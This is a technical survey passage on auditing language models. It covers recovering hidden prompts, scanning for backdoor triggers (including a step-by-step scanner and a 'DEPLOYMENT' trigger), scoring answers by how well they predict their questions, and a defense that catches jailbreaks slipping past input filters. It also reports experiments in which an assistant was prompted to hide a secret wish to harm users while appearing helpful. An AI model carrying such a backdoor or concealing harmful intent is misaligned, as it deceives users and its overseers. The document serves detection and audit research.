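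BayesPrompt's readable questions often differ from the true ones. For the answer "Roger Federer", the true question asked who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles. BayesPrompt produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". For a question about the two sides in the First World War, it produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the answer listed beside it is "France". A short answer fits many questions, so no method could reliably recover the original question. But the second example also fails as a search for any question that produces the given answer, because its question seems to lead to a different one.

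The sampler's main theoretical advantage is that it can produce a range of questions in proportion to their posterior probability. The experiments kept only the last question from each run, so they don't show how well the sampler covers that range. By the end of a run, the sampler accepted only about 2% of proposed changes. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that it starts in a region of probable questions and makes precise edits. It could equally mean that the sampler rarely gets far from the backward model's first guess.

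### Discovering backdoor triggers

Limiting the search to plausible prompts fails when someone has planted a backdoor, because the attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type. A backward model trained on web text would give such a string almost no probability, and an inverse model trained on the target's answers to ordinary prompts would have no examples of it. Researchers therefore look for traces of the trigger inside the target.

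Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that it writes a message itself. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. The model often reproduces training examples, trigger included.
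2. Collect the strings that recur across these texts.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the reply more predictable and different from the usual one, and the model processes the string almost separately from the question.
4. Run the ten best candidates and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's replies.

The model writes its training prompts from the beginning, so this method doesn't require it to reason from a bad output back to the trigger, which the reversal curse makes difficult. The method might work less well when the training that planted the backdoor never rewarded the model for predicting the trigger, as with the backdoored models of Shen and colleagues.

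The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner's last step depends on the kind of backdoor. For fixed sentences, it measures how alike the replies become, and for insecure code, it uses a program that finds vulnerabilities. An auditor looking for some other behavior would need another test.

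Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that altered versions often work. In one very small model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes backdoors easier to detect but the real trigger harder to identify. One string the scanner found more than doubled the rate of insecure code, yet did not resemble the true trigger. An attacker could also train a model to ignore altered versions of the trigger.

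In other cases, a method gets close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor who discarded every candidate that failed when run would have missed the connection to deployment. It is better to treat a group of related candidates as a topic and try many variations on it.

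Some searches start from the suspected behavior and look for the trigger's exact words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind had not been shown to find the true trigger, and that a search must exclude words naturally associated with the output. Otherwise, a search for what makes a model call a review positive might return "wonderful". In *CSO-LLM* (2026), class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) recovered triggers far better than several rival methods, especially the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the same trigger in models with backdoors that lengthen their replies. Depending on the model and dataset, CSO scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, and the baseline between 7 and 19. For the trigger "Briefly", CSO scored between 14 and 19 out of 20, and the baseline always scored zero.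 These scores probably count tokens, since the totals are ten times the length of each trigger.

A trigger can also be a situation, such as a model detecting that it is not being monitored. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers from the bad output alone. They looked for a change to the model's internal state that would make it produce that output in response to ordinary prompts. They then interpreted the change with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states into thousands of features that researchers can label.

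This worked on simple backdoors. For a model that refused any request related to fruit, the features that best explained the refusal concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher built a backdoored model and another had to find its trigger from a fixed reply about pseudoscience. The features concerned astrology and divine guidance, and after a few rounds of test prompts, the second researcher identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

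The method failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found internal changes that made the model warn people about bananas, but none had a recognizable connection with peanuts. Like pseudoprompts, these changes produced the output without explaining it. Qin and colleagues point out that an auditor could have asked this model "Who should not eat bananas?" They doubt that a direct question would expose a hidden hiring bias so easily.

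## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts its question

Besides searching for inputs that trigger a given output, an auditor can use a backward model to score an answer to a known question. The score is the probability the model assigns to the user's question, given the answer. A specific answer should make its question fairly probable, but a vague one like "It depends" could follow almost any question.

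### The combined score

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used this idea in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to make chatbots less dull. Asked "How old are you?", a model trained on film subtitles ranked "I don't know" first, with an average log-probability of −0.79, and "Twenty-five" much lower, at −1.64.

Let x be the question, y an answer, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. The combined score is

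score = (1 − λ) log P(y | x) + λ log P(x | y)

By Bayes' rule, log P(x | y) equals log P(y | x) + log P(x) − log P(y). Substituting this gives

score = log P(y | x) − λ log P(y) + λ log P(x)

All the candidates answer the same question, so the last term is the same for each. The middle term lowers the score of any answer that is common regardless of the question.

Suppose one message in 1,000 is "How old are you?" People reply "I don't know" 10% of the time and "Twenty-five" 2% of the time, so the forward probability of "I don't know" is five times as high. Across all messages, "I don't know" makes up 5% of replies and "Twenty-five" 0.01%. By Bayes' rule, the backward probability, that of the question given the answer, is 0.2% for "I don't know" and 20% for "Twenty-five". With λ at 0.5, the score ranks answers by the square root of the product of the forward and backward probabilities. This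 is 0.014 for "I don't know" and 0.063 for "Twenty-five", so the more specific answer ranks higher.

The backward term requires a complete answer, so it can't easily guide the writing of one. Li and colleagues had the forward model write a long list of candidates and then reranked them, which helps only if the list contains a good answer. On Twitter conversations, the number of distinct word pairs per word written rose from 0.107 to 0.270, and BLEU against human replies rose from 4.31 to 5.22.

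The penalty on generic answers is approximate, because separately trained forward and backward networks may not satisfy Bayes' rule together. An answer can also raise its backward score by repeating the question, whatever else it contains.

### Time-reversed language models

Yerram and colleagues tested three models as judges: their backward-trained model, their prompted forward model, and a third that they trained to work in either token order.

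They ranked answers by the backward probability alone. The forward probability still matters, because the forward model is more likely to write some candidates than others. In theory, this selection approximates sampling answers in proportion to P(y | x) × P(x | y)^α, where α depends on how strongly the selection favors high scores. This is the same trade-off as the combined score with λ = α / (1 + α). Selecting by the forward model's own probability only makes its likely answers more likely, much like lowering the temperature.

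Their main test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied requests. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each request, and each scoring method picked one. GPT-4 then compared the chosen answer with one it had written itself. Yerram and colleagues repeated the test with two Mixtral models, comparing the smaller model's answers with the larger model's. The table shows the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length because the judge tends to prefer long answers.

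| Scoring model | What it scores | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Mixtral 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-trained | Question given answer | 32.4 | 31.8 | 44.1 |
| Trained on both orders, used backward | Question given answer | 31.2 | 32.6 | 44.3 |
| Trained on both orders, used forward | Question given answer | 30.6 | 29.4 | 42.9 |
| Forward, prompted | Question given answer | 29.2 | 32.0 | 42.1 |
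| The model that wrote the answers | Answer given question | 27.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 |
| A separate forward model | Answer given question | 24.3 | 28.7 | 40.1 |

With Gemini, the backward-trained model beat self-scoring by 5.4 points on AlpacaEval. With the two Mixtral models, it won by only 1.1 and 0.6 points, less than the standard errors of the win rates. On the smaller Mixtral, its lead was 5.1 points before the correction for answer length, so most of that lead probably came from picking longer answers. Longer answers tend to contain more clues to their question, which biases backward scores in their favor. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, and a judge can prefer a false answer.

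### Matching passages to questions

Backward scoring made a much larger difference when the task was finding a source. Yerram and colleagues searched news articles for the sentence that best supported each sentence of a short summary. The backward-trained model picked the article sentence that made the summary sentence most probable, and its choices scored 53.2 out of 100 on an embedding-based measure of similarity. A forward model that computed the probability of each article sentence given the summary scored 9.3.

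Reading backward accounts for little of this difference. A forward model prompted to score the summary sentence given the article sentence reached 45.0, while a backward-trained model that scored the article sentence given the summary reached only 7.6. The choice of which text to score matters more, because the probability of an article sentence depends heavily on its length and on how ordinary its wording is, which favors short, bland sentences. Scoring the summary sentence avoids this problem because its text is the same for every candidate.

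The same choice mattered in document search. On a set of web questions, the backward-trained model's top-ranked passage was relevant 28.4% of the time, compared with 21.1% for a forward model that scored the passage given the question. On medical documents, the backward-trained model scored 43.2 out of 100 for ranking quality and the forward model scored 3.9, but the prompted forward model did better than both, at 48.1.

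### Filtering the questions that a response suggests

Yerram and colleagues also used generated questions to catch jailbreaks. Many chatbots have an input filter, a program that blocks harmful requests before the model answers. A jailbreak can disguise a request well enough to pass the filter, but the response may still make its purpose obvious. Their defense has four steps:

1. Run the user's question through the input filter, and refuse to answer if the filter flags it.
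2. Otherwise, let the chatbot write a response but don't show it yet.
3. Have a time-reversed model generate several questions that could have led to the response.
4. Run these through the same filter. Block the response if the number of flagged questions exceeds a threshold.

The filter, based on GPT-3.5, missed 11 of 43 human-labeled harmful questions. The researchers tested the defense on those 11 and on 72 jailbreaks that the filter also missed. To measure false alarms, they used 48 safe questions written to look suspicious and 49 ordinary ones. The table shows error rates in percent.

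| Question generator | Threshold | Jailbreaks missed | Other harmful questions missed | Suspicious-looking safe questions blocked | Ordinary questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-trained | 2 | 52.8 | 18.2 | 0 | 8 |
| Backward-trained | 4 | 65.3 | 27.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Backward-trained | 6 | 69.4 | 27.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Forward, prompted | 2 | 36.1 | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| Forward, prompted | 4 | 55.6 | 36.4 | 12 | 0 |
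| Forward, prompted | 6 | 70.8 | 45.5 | 6 | 0 |

The input filter alone missed every harmful question in these two sets, so even the weakest result improves on it. But the backward-trained model still let through more than half of the jailbreaks at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, the prompted forward model caught more attacks but blocked many more of the safe questions that look suspicious.

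Yerram and colleagues call the effect on false alarms negligible, but that is hard to accept for a public chatbot. A chatbot that blocked 2% of ordinary questions would wrongly refuse 20,000 in every million, and one that blocked 8% would wrongly refuse 80,000. The test included only 49 ordinary questions, so a single question accounts for about 2%, and the true rates could be quite different.

A simpler defense is to filter the response itself. On the human-labeled set, GPT-3.5 missed 32.6% of harmful cases this way and blocked 15.8% of safe ones. Some of these errors came from alarming words in harmless contexts, and a generated question can leave those words out.

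The defense needs only a plausible question that is harmful in the same way as the user's actual question, so a backward model's tendency to guess the ordinary version of a prompt is useful here.

### Reverse Reward

Yin and colleagues applied the combined score to mathematics and called the method Reverse Reward. They first fine-tuned LEDOM on 100,000 worked examples. A forward model writes several solutions to a problem, and LEDOM computes the probability of the problem given each solution. The method picks the solution with the best combined score.

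They tested three forward models on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two American high school math competitions. In the main results, QwenMath's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3% on AIME, and DeepSeekMath's rose from 12.5% to 27.5% on AMC. The table converts the percentages into numbers of problems solved. Greedy decoding writes one solution from the most probable tokens, and random choice picks one of the sampled solutions without evaluating them.

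| Competition | Forward model | Greedy decoding | Random choice (average) | Reverse Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | DeepSeekMath | 3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| | QwenMath | 5 | 3.4 | 7 |
| | OpenMath2 | 3 | 3.0 | 5 |
| AMC 2023 (40 problems) | DeepSeekMath | 5 | 7.4 | 11 |
| | QwenMath | 22 | 19.3 | 23 |
| | OpenMath2 | 16 | 9.9 | 16 |

QwenMath's gain on AIME is two problems, which could easily be luck. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on such tests, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in the scores. DeepSeekMath's gain of six problems on AMC is harder to dismiss, but random choice alone accounts for 2.4 of them.

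Results are steadier on larger tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Reverse Reward beat greedy decoding by 1.0 to 2.8 points and random choice by 2.9 to 8.8, so the score helps pick better solutions. But the score also includes the forward model's own probability, which neither baseline uses to choose among samples, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from LEDOM.

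The number of solutions per problem is also unclear. The paper gives 64 with its main results but 4 in its appendix. The difference affects how impressive the gains are and how much compute the method needs, since LEDOM must score every solution.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare Reverse Reward with trained verifiers, models trained on labeled examples to recognize correct solutions. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. Its verifier was trained on about 618,000 problems, each with six solutions marked right or wrong. Using it to choose among 256 solutions raised the number of problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter model, apparently the same QwenMath, from 5 to 10 on AIME and from 25 to 30 on AMC.

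Even a majority vote may beat Reverse Reward. In the Qwen report, taking the most common final answer among eight solutions, which requires no second model, raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.7% on GSM8K and from 83.6% to 87.1% on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. Reverse Reward's gains for QwenMath were 0.5 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH-500. The test settings differ, so these figures don't show which method is better.

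All three forward models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are about two years old. They are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, for which these competitions are no longer a serious test. Nobody has shown that a 7-billion-parameter backward model can identify the mistakes of a model that rarely makes errors at this level.

### Which errors the score can catch

In the abstract of their July 2026 version, Yin and colleagues say they prove that the combined score penalizes false reasoning "whose backward reconstruction degrades". They compare a correct solution with a false one to which the forward model assigns the same probability. They assume that the backward model assigns the problem a lower probability given the false solution than given the correct one, and conclude that the false solution gets the lower combined score. This follows immediately from the definition of the score.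 The proof doesn't establish whether false reasoning actually predicts the problem worse, which is an empirical question.

A theorem by Yerram and colleagues is more substantial but applies to a simplified setting, in which a forward model makes mistakes by answering a question that differs by one token from the one it was asked. Asked about the capital of Australia, it might describe Vienna, the capital of Austria. If similar questions have sufficiently different answers, a backward model given that description would assign zero probability to the question about Australia. The theorem does not cover cases where the forward model incorrectly answers the question it was asked.

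Yin and colleagues offer a similar example as evidence. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she must begin the download again. The solution that the forward model ranked highest resumed the download where it had stopped instead of starting over, and it added a second restart. Reverse Reward picked a correct solution. The table adds an invented third solution that meets every condition but divides 200 by 2 incorrectly.

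| Solution | Minutes | Correct? | Does it fit the problem as stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 20 + 100 | 160 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 + 20 + 60 + 20 | 140 | No | No, it resumes the download |
| 40 + 20 + 120 | 180 | No | Yes, apart from the arithmetic |

Given the second solution, a backward model should assign a lower probability to the problem's statement that Carla must start again. The third solution includes the file size, the speed and the fresh start, so it predicts the problem about as well as the correct one does. The backward model would score it lower only if it detected the division error.

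Research on detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements) provides better evidence on how often false answers predict their questions worse than true ones do. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) prompted ordinary forward models to rebuild each question five times from its answer, and flagged the answer if the rebuilt questions differed too much from the original. For answers by Llama-2 7B, three models together reached an AUC of 0.87 on questions about film casts and 0.82 on questions about book authors and dates. These tasks suit the method because a true cast list nearly identifies the film, while an invented one doesn't. Yehuda and colleagues concede that consistent falsehoods may escape detection.

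The same method performed worse when *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a broader set of seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and common misconceptions. Its AUC averaged 0.71 on one Llama model and 0.72 on another. That is about as good as semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. False answers therefore tend to predict their questions worse than true ones do, but in nearly three out of ten comparisons the false answer scores higher. Since these tests used forward models, they are only indirect evidence about LEDOM.

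Deliberate concealment is harder to catch than an honest mistake. Suppose an auditor asks the shopping assistant, "Does this heater have any known faults?" If it replies by praising the heater's design, a backward model would give the question a low probability, and the auditor could flag the reply as evasive. But "No, this heater has no known faults" and "Yes, this heater has a faulty thermostat" predict the question equally well, so the auditor can't use the score to tell which is true.

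## Testing guesses about a hidden instruction with a forward model

An auditor who already suspects a particular hidden instruction doesn't need a backward model to propose it. The auditor can write down the suspected instruction and a rival explanation, then use an ordinary forward model to compute which one makes the product's answers more probable. Comparing a few candidates is much easier than searching through all possible prompts, but it works only if at least one candidate is close to the truth.

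### Adding up evidence over many answers

Let A and B be two hypotheses about the hidden prompt, q a question and y the product's answer. The log-likelihood ratio is

Λ(y) = log P(y | A, q) − log P(y | B, q)

A positive value favors A and a negative one B. If the answers come from separate conversations, their log ratios add. In the shopping assistant example, a glowing paragraph has a probability of 0.10 if the developer ordered the promotion and 0.02 if there is no instruction, so its log ratio is log 5, or 1.6 nats. Three such paragraphs add up to 4.8 nats, a factor of 125. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 10 by 125 gives odds of 12.5 to 1 in favor of promotion. The auditor applies the prior only once, so she can combine any number of answers without the correction that a backward model's posteriors require.

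Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that when both probabilities are correct, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more true cases. But to get correct probabilities, the auditor has to run the target itself under each candidate instruction and read its token probabilities, which few outsiders can do.

Chen and colleagues' test for copied prompts compares the text of the answers, so it doesn't need probabilities. Its AUC was 0.876 when both products ran the same underlying model but averaged 0.725 when the models differed. On one set of short-answer questions, adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547. A developer could therefore hide a copied prompt from this test by changing the style of the answers.

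### Scoring answers with a base model

Some hidden instructions leave no visible trace in the text, and researchers call such signals subliminal. For example, one model passed a preference for cats to another through lists of numbers, and *Subliminal Learning* reports the same effect for owls.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether a base model's probabilities can reveal such signals. The idea comes from the persona selection model, a theory that a model learns to imitate many characters while it trains on human text, and that post-training then selects one of them as the assistant. If so, the base model should already assign suitable probabilities to the writing of an owl lover or a secretly hostile assistant. The Anthropic researchers who described the theory are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it explains.

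Persona-header likelihood evaluation (PHLE) gives the base model a plain-text transcript that starts with a header describing the assistant, for example as one that "secretly wants to inflict harm upon the user", followed by the user's question and the answer. The base model computes the log-probability of the answer. The auditor then repeats this with a different header and takes the difference between the two log-probabilities. The method needs no training or labeled examples.

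In the main experiment, the post-trained version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, wrote the answers, and the base version scored them. The questions were 300 everyday dilemmas, such as "The cashier gave me $20 too much change. What should I do?" Olmo answered each question four times, using two or three sentences each time. One system prompt gave Olmo a secret desire to harm the user, but instructed it to act helpful, harmless and honest because this situation offered no opportunity for harm. Another replaced the desire to harm with a desire to become the user's closest friend. Other prompts instructed Olmo to love owls, eagles or trains, and the control used only Olmo's default system message.

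To remove overt clues, Amram then used keyword filters to delete answers that mentioned animals or trains, or that used words such as "harm", "secret" or "revenge". An Olmo judge rejected answers that seemed harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. This left 1,035 of 1,200 answers from the secretly harmful assistant and 1,032 from the control. In a separate test with questions that made harm easy, the judge rated 5.8% of the secretly harmful assistant's replies as harmful, the same rate as the control's, so a reader could not have told the two apart by their misbehavior.

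The remaining answers look ordinary. When asked about a group member who had done little work, the secretly harmful assistant advised a private talk, and the secretly friendly one advised raising the problem politely with the team. The base model's log-likelihood ratio for harm over friendship was +0.7 for the first answer, making it about twice as probable under the harm header, and −1.4 for the second, making it about four times as probable under the friendship header.

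One answer is weak evidence, so Amram also summed the ratios over 30 answers to different questions. For comparison, GPT-4.1 and the Olmo model that wrote the answers were each shown both system prompts and asked which one was used for each answer. The table shows AUCs, with the better of these two prompted classifiers in the last column.

| Hidden prompts compared | Type of answer | Base model, 1 answer | Base model, 30 answers | Better prompted classifier, 30 answers |
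|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or none | Text | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Text | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Owls or trains | Text | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Owls or eagles | Text | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Owls or trains | Numbers | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles | Numbers | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Owls or none | Numbers | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

For secret harm against no instruction, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and Olmo, asked about its own answers, scored 0.36. An AUC far below 0.5 means a classifier found a real difference but attributed it to the wrong prompt. On the owl numbers in the last row, the two classifiers scored 0.02 and 0.21. An auditor would need labeled examples to know that these verdicts should be reversed.

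The probabilities Olmo assigns to answers under the real instructions separate these prompts almost perfectly, so Olmo has information that it fails to output when prompted for it. This is a small example of latent knowledge, though nothing suggests that the failure was deliberate. The result is weak evidence about how well today's chatbots work as classifiers, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Olmo has only 7 billion parameters.

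On number sequences, the base model could not distinguish harmful secret instructions from friendly ones (0.52). All the instructions were also in a system prompt, and secrets trained into a model's weights may be harder to detect.

### What the scores respond to

The base model could have reached the AUC of 0.94 for secret harm without detecting harm, because the harmful assistant's prompt also told it to have a secret and to act helpful, harmless and honest, and the control's prompt did not. When Amram replaced the harm header with a generic one that mentions a hidden intention without saying what it is, the AUC was 0.95. The generic header also separated the owl-loving answers from the control with an AUC of 1.00, although the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. Its scores therefore mostly reflect that the assistant had some instruction.

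Detecting that a product has some instruction is of little use, because so many products have one. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, departed from the model's official prompt format, some by adding hidden system prompts. Even a system prompt consisting of a single space changed the verdict of MET, a test of whether a provider serves the model it advertises, on three of five models. An auditor who compares a suspected instruction with "no instruction" may therefore be detecting only the provider's formatting.

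The comparison between secret harm and secret friendship is better evidence because the two prompts differ only in the secret. Its AUC of 0.88 depends on the right headers. None of the header pairs about animals or trains separated the two sets of answers in the right direction, and a less specific pair, "hidden harmful intention" against "hidden benevolent intention", lowered the AUC to 0.56 for Olmo. The same pair gave 0.79 when Amram repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B as both writer and scorer.

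The exact wording of a header matters less than its content. Three rewordings of the owl and train headers, one as short as "The assistant's favorite animal is the owl", left the AUC between 0.87 and 1.00. Weaker instructions in Olmo's system prompt were harder to detect. When the prompt only stated a favorite or a fascination, the AUC for owls against trains dropped to between 0.59 and 0.77. A developer's mild preference for one product might be equally hard to detect.

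Part of the signal in text comes from word choice. When the system prompts also told the assistants not to mention their animal, the base model could barely separate owls from eagles in text (AUC 0.56), but it could still separate them somewhat in numbers (0.70). Answer length explains little, since removing its effect changed no AUC by more than 0.05 with 30 answers.

A broader test gave the base model six hypotheses: no instruction, secret harm, secret friendship, a secret love of owls, an open love of owls and an open love of trains. Given 30 answers, it picked the right hypothesis 56% of the time, against 17% for guessing. With Qwen, it was right 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 and the post-trained Olmo did no better than chance because they chose "no instruction" for most answers. Amram had to leave out a seventh hypothesis, that the assistant is helpful, harmless and honest, because the base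 model gives that description the highest probability for almost anything a chatbot writes. This is a serious gap for an audit, where the innocent explanation is usually the most likely one.

### Using a different company's base model

An outsider rarely has the base version of a commercial chatbot, so it matters whether a different base model works. Amram used the Qwen base model to score Olmo's answers. In separating secret harm from no instruction, it reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Olmo's own base model. The Olmo base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own base model. The post-trained models transferred less well, even though they received the exact system prompts. Qwen's post-trained model reached an AUC of 0.61 on Olmo's answers, and Olmo's reached 0.73 on Qwen's.

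Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they train on similar text, while each company's post-training changes its models differently. If so, an assistant with a hidden wish to harm might borrow the style of characters that appear in everyone's training data. This is speculation, and the transfer was weaker when separating harm from friendship, at 0.77 for the Qwen base model and 0.68 for the Olmo one. The models in both families are also small, so nobody knows how well an open base model would score a leading chatbot's answers.

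Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that subliminal signals come from links that training creates between certain tokens, such as "owl" and "087", so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. These links can be hard to see inside the network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that when a prompt had created a preference for an animal, the unprompted model's activations showed no sign of that animal while the model read the numbers. A likelihood test may succeed where a search of the activations fails because it starts with the right hypothesis and can add up tiny differences in probability over many answers.

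### Why the scores overstate the evidence

An AUC measures only how well a method ranks cases, and an auditor with one product has nothing to rank it against. The auditor needs to know what a score of 10 nats, for example, means. If the score were a true log-likelihood ratio and the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, 10 nats would mean odds of about 22,000 to 1.

Amram checked this by fitting the formula

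P(A | Λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aΛ + b)))

to scores of answers whose source was known. If scores can be taken at face value, the score is calibrated, and a is 1 and b is 0. For sums of 30 answers that compare secret harm with no instruction, a was 0.19 and b was −2.13. A sum of 10 nats then gives a probability of 44%, so what looked like overwhelming evidence of harm points slightly toward innocence. The break-even point is about 11 nats.

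The offset b builds up because the base model makes a similar error on every answer. An answer that favors neither hypothesis still scores about 0.37 nats in favor of harm, perhaps because the harm header also describes a helpful and honest assistant. Over 30 answers, that adds up to 11 nats. The value of a is low because many differences between the two scores are noise, unrelated to who wrote the answer. When the model that wrote the answers scored them under the real system prompts, the slopes were between 0.9 and 1.4, so the overstatement comes mainly from using a substitute for the true likelihoods.

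Forensic linguists have the same problem when they test whether two texts share an author. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, note that existing methods need a separate calibration step, and that long or repetitive texts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. They propose corrections for length and repetition that need no calibration data. The better of the two corrections beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of the paper's tests.

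Forensic scientists often measure the total error with the log-likelihood-ratio cost. With LR as the likelihood ratio before taking logarithms, it is

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) when A is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) when B is true]

A perfect method has a cost of 0, and a method that always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, has a cost of 1. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the cost splits into a ranking error and a calibration error. A confident wrong answer adds much more to the cost than a hesitant wrong one.

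Amram reports a loss that equals this cost multiplied by 0.693. For secret harm against no instruction, the raw sums over 30 answers had a loss of 2.115, or a cost of about 3.1. So although the method had an AUC of 0.94, its cost was about three times that of reporting no evidence. After calibration, the cost fell to 0.5.

To calibrate the score, the auditor runs the target under each candidate instruction, scores the resulting answers and fits a and b to them. Amram fitted a and b on half the questions and tested them on the other half. Values fitted on another model's answers failed, with slopes wrong by as much as a factor of ten. Values fitted to a different pair of hypotheses could also leave the score worse than no evidence. Barlow and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in criminal cases, where texts suitable for comparison with a threatening letter, for example, may be rare.

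The experiment was a best case because the calibration data came from the same model that was being tested. For a commercial chatbot, both calibration and replaying a recovered system prompt require access to the underlying model without the developer's system prompt.

### Finding the instruction without a list

Writing hypotheses by hand fails when nobody thinks of the right one. Hu and colleagues, who proved that enough data from a prompted model identifies its prompt, designed SALVE (search-aided latent verbalization) to find that prompt without a list. The algorithm has three parts:

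1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt's token embeddings would normally go. Use gradients to adjust them until the model gives the observed responses the highest possible probability. The result, called a soft prompt, corresponds to no actual words.
2. Leave the soft prompt in place and ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model's reply puts the soft prompt into words, but one attempt often yields something generic such as "You are a helpful assistant."
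3. Build the reply sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best drafts. Use each of these 64 drafts as a real system prompt, measure how well it predicts 256 of the responses, and keep the best four.

The test data were number lists from a Qwen2.5 7B model that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Hu and colleagues ran each method five times per animal. The table shows each method's average loss on held-out responses (lower is a better fit) and how many of its 20 recovered prompts named the animal.

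| Prompt or method | Loss | Prompts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO (repeated soft prompts, no sentence search) | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA (gradient search over tokens) | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini proposing prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

For the cat data, one SALVE prompt began by describing an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". A version of SALVE that sampled whole prompts and kept the best one also named the animal in 18 runs, so in this test the soft prompt mattered more than the sentence search. Four other methods or variants, not shown in the table, never named the animal.

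The methods failed for different reasons. GBDA and GCG found gibberish strings, like the pseudoprompts that other searches produce, though these fit the numbers better than an empty prompt does. GPT-5.4-mini wrote readable prompts about solving number puzzles, because it had only the lists and their scores. In another test, the hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern visible in the output, and GPT-5.4-mini found it in all five runs.

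A readable prompt with a low loss can still be wrong. LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data expressed admiration for cats. SALVE did much worse when the researchers created the preference by changing the model's internal states directly instead of using a prompt, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In 36 others, its candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected one that fit the data better. There may be no prompt that describes such a change well, so the best-fitting prompt can leave out what the auditor most wants to know.

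Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on data that no prompted model had written. They selected 25,000 pairs of answers from a public collection used to train chatbots, in which one answer in each pair is marked as better. They chose pairs for which an instruction to flatter the user made a small model favor the marked answer more strongly. They made a second selection with an instruction to be evil. SALVE then used five models to search for prompts that explained the choices. Another language model read each recovered prompt and predicted what training on the data would teach. Its predictions included the right trait 62% of the time for flattery and 74% for malice, and almost never for randomly chosen pairs. Some of the prompts also contained invented details, such as being "very judgmental about carbs".

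SALVE is therefore a promising way to check training data before anyone trains a model on it. It is harder to use on a commercial product because it needs the model's weights and, in these experiments, 10,000 responses. One run takes about an hour and a half on a data-center GPU.

### Proposing backward and scoring forward

The three approaches get their hypotheses and priors from different places.

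| | Backward model | PHLE | SALVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of hypotheses | The backward model's samples | The auditor | A soft prompt fitted to the data |
| Prior | How often such text appears in the training data | Whatever the auditor chooses | None stated, though the model tends to write familiar kinds of prompts |
| Outputs needed | One | About 30 | Thousands |
| Access to the target | None beyond its text | Text, plus the ability to run the model under each hypothesis for calibration | Weights |

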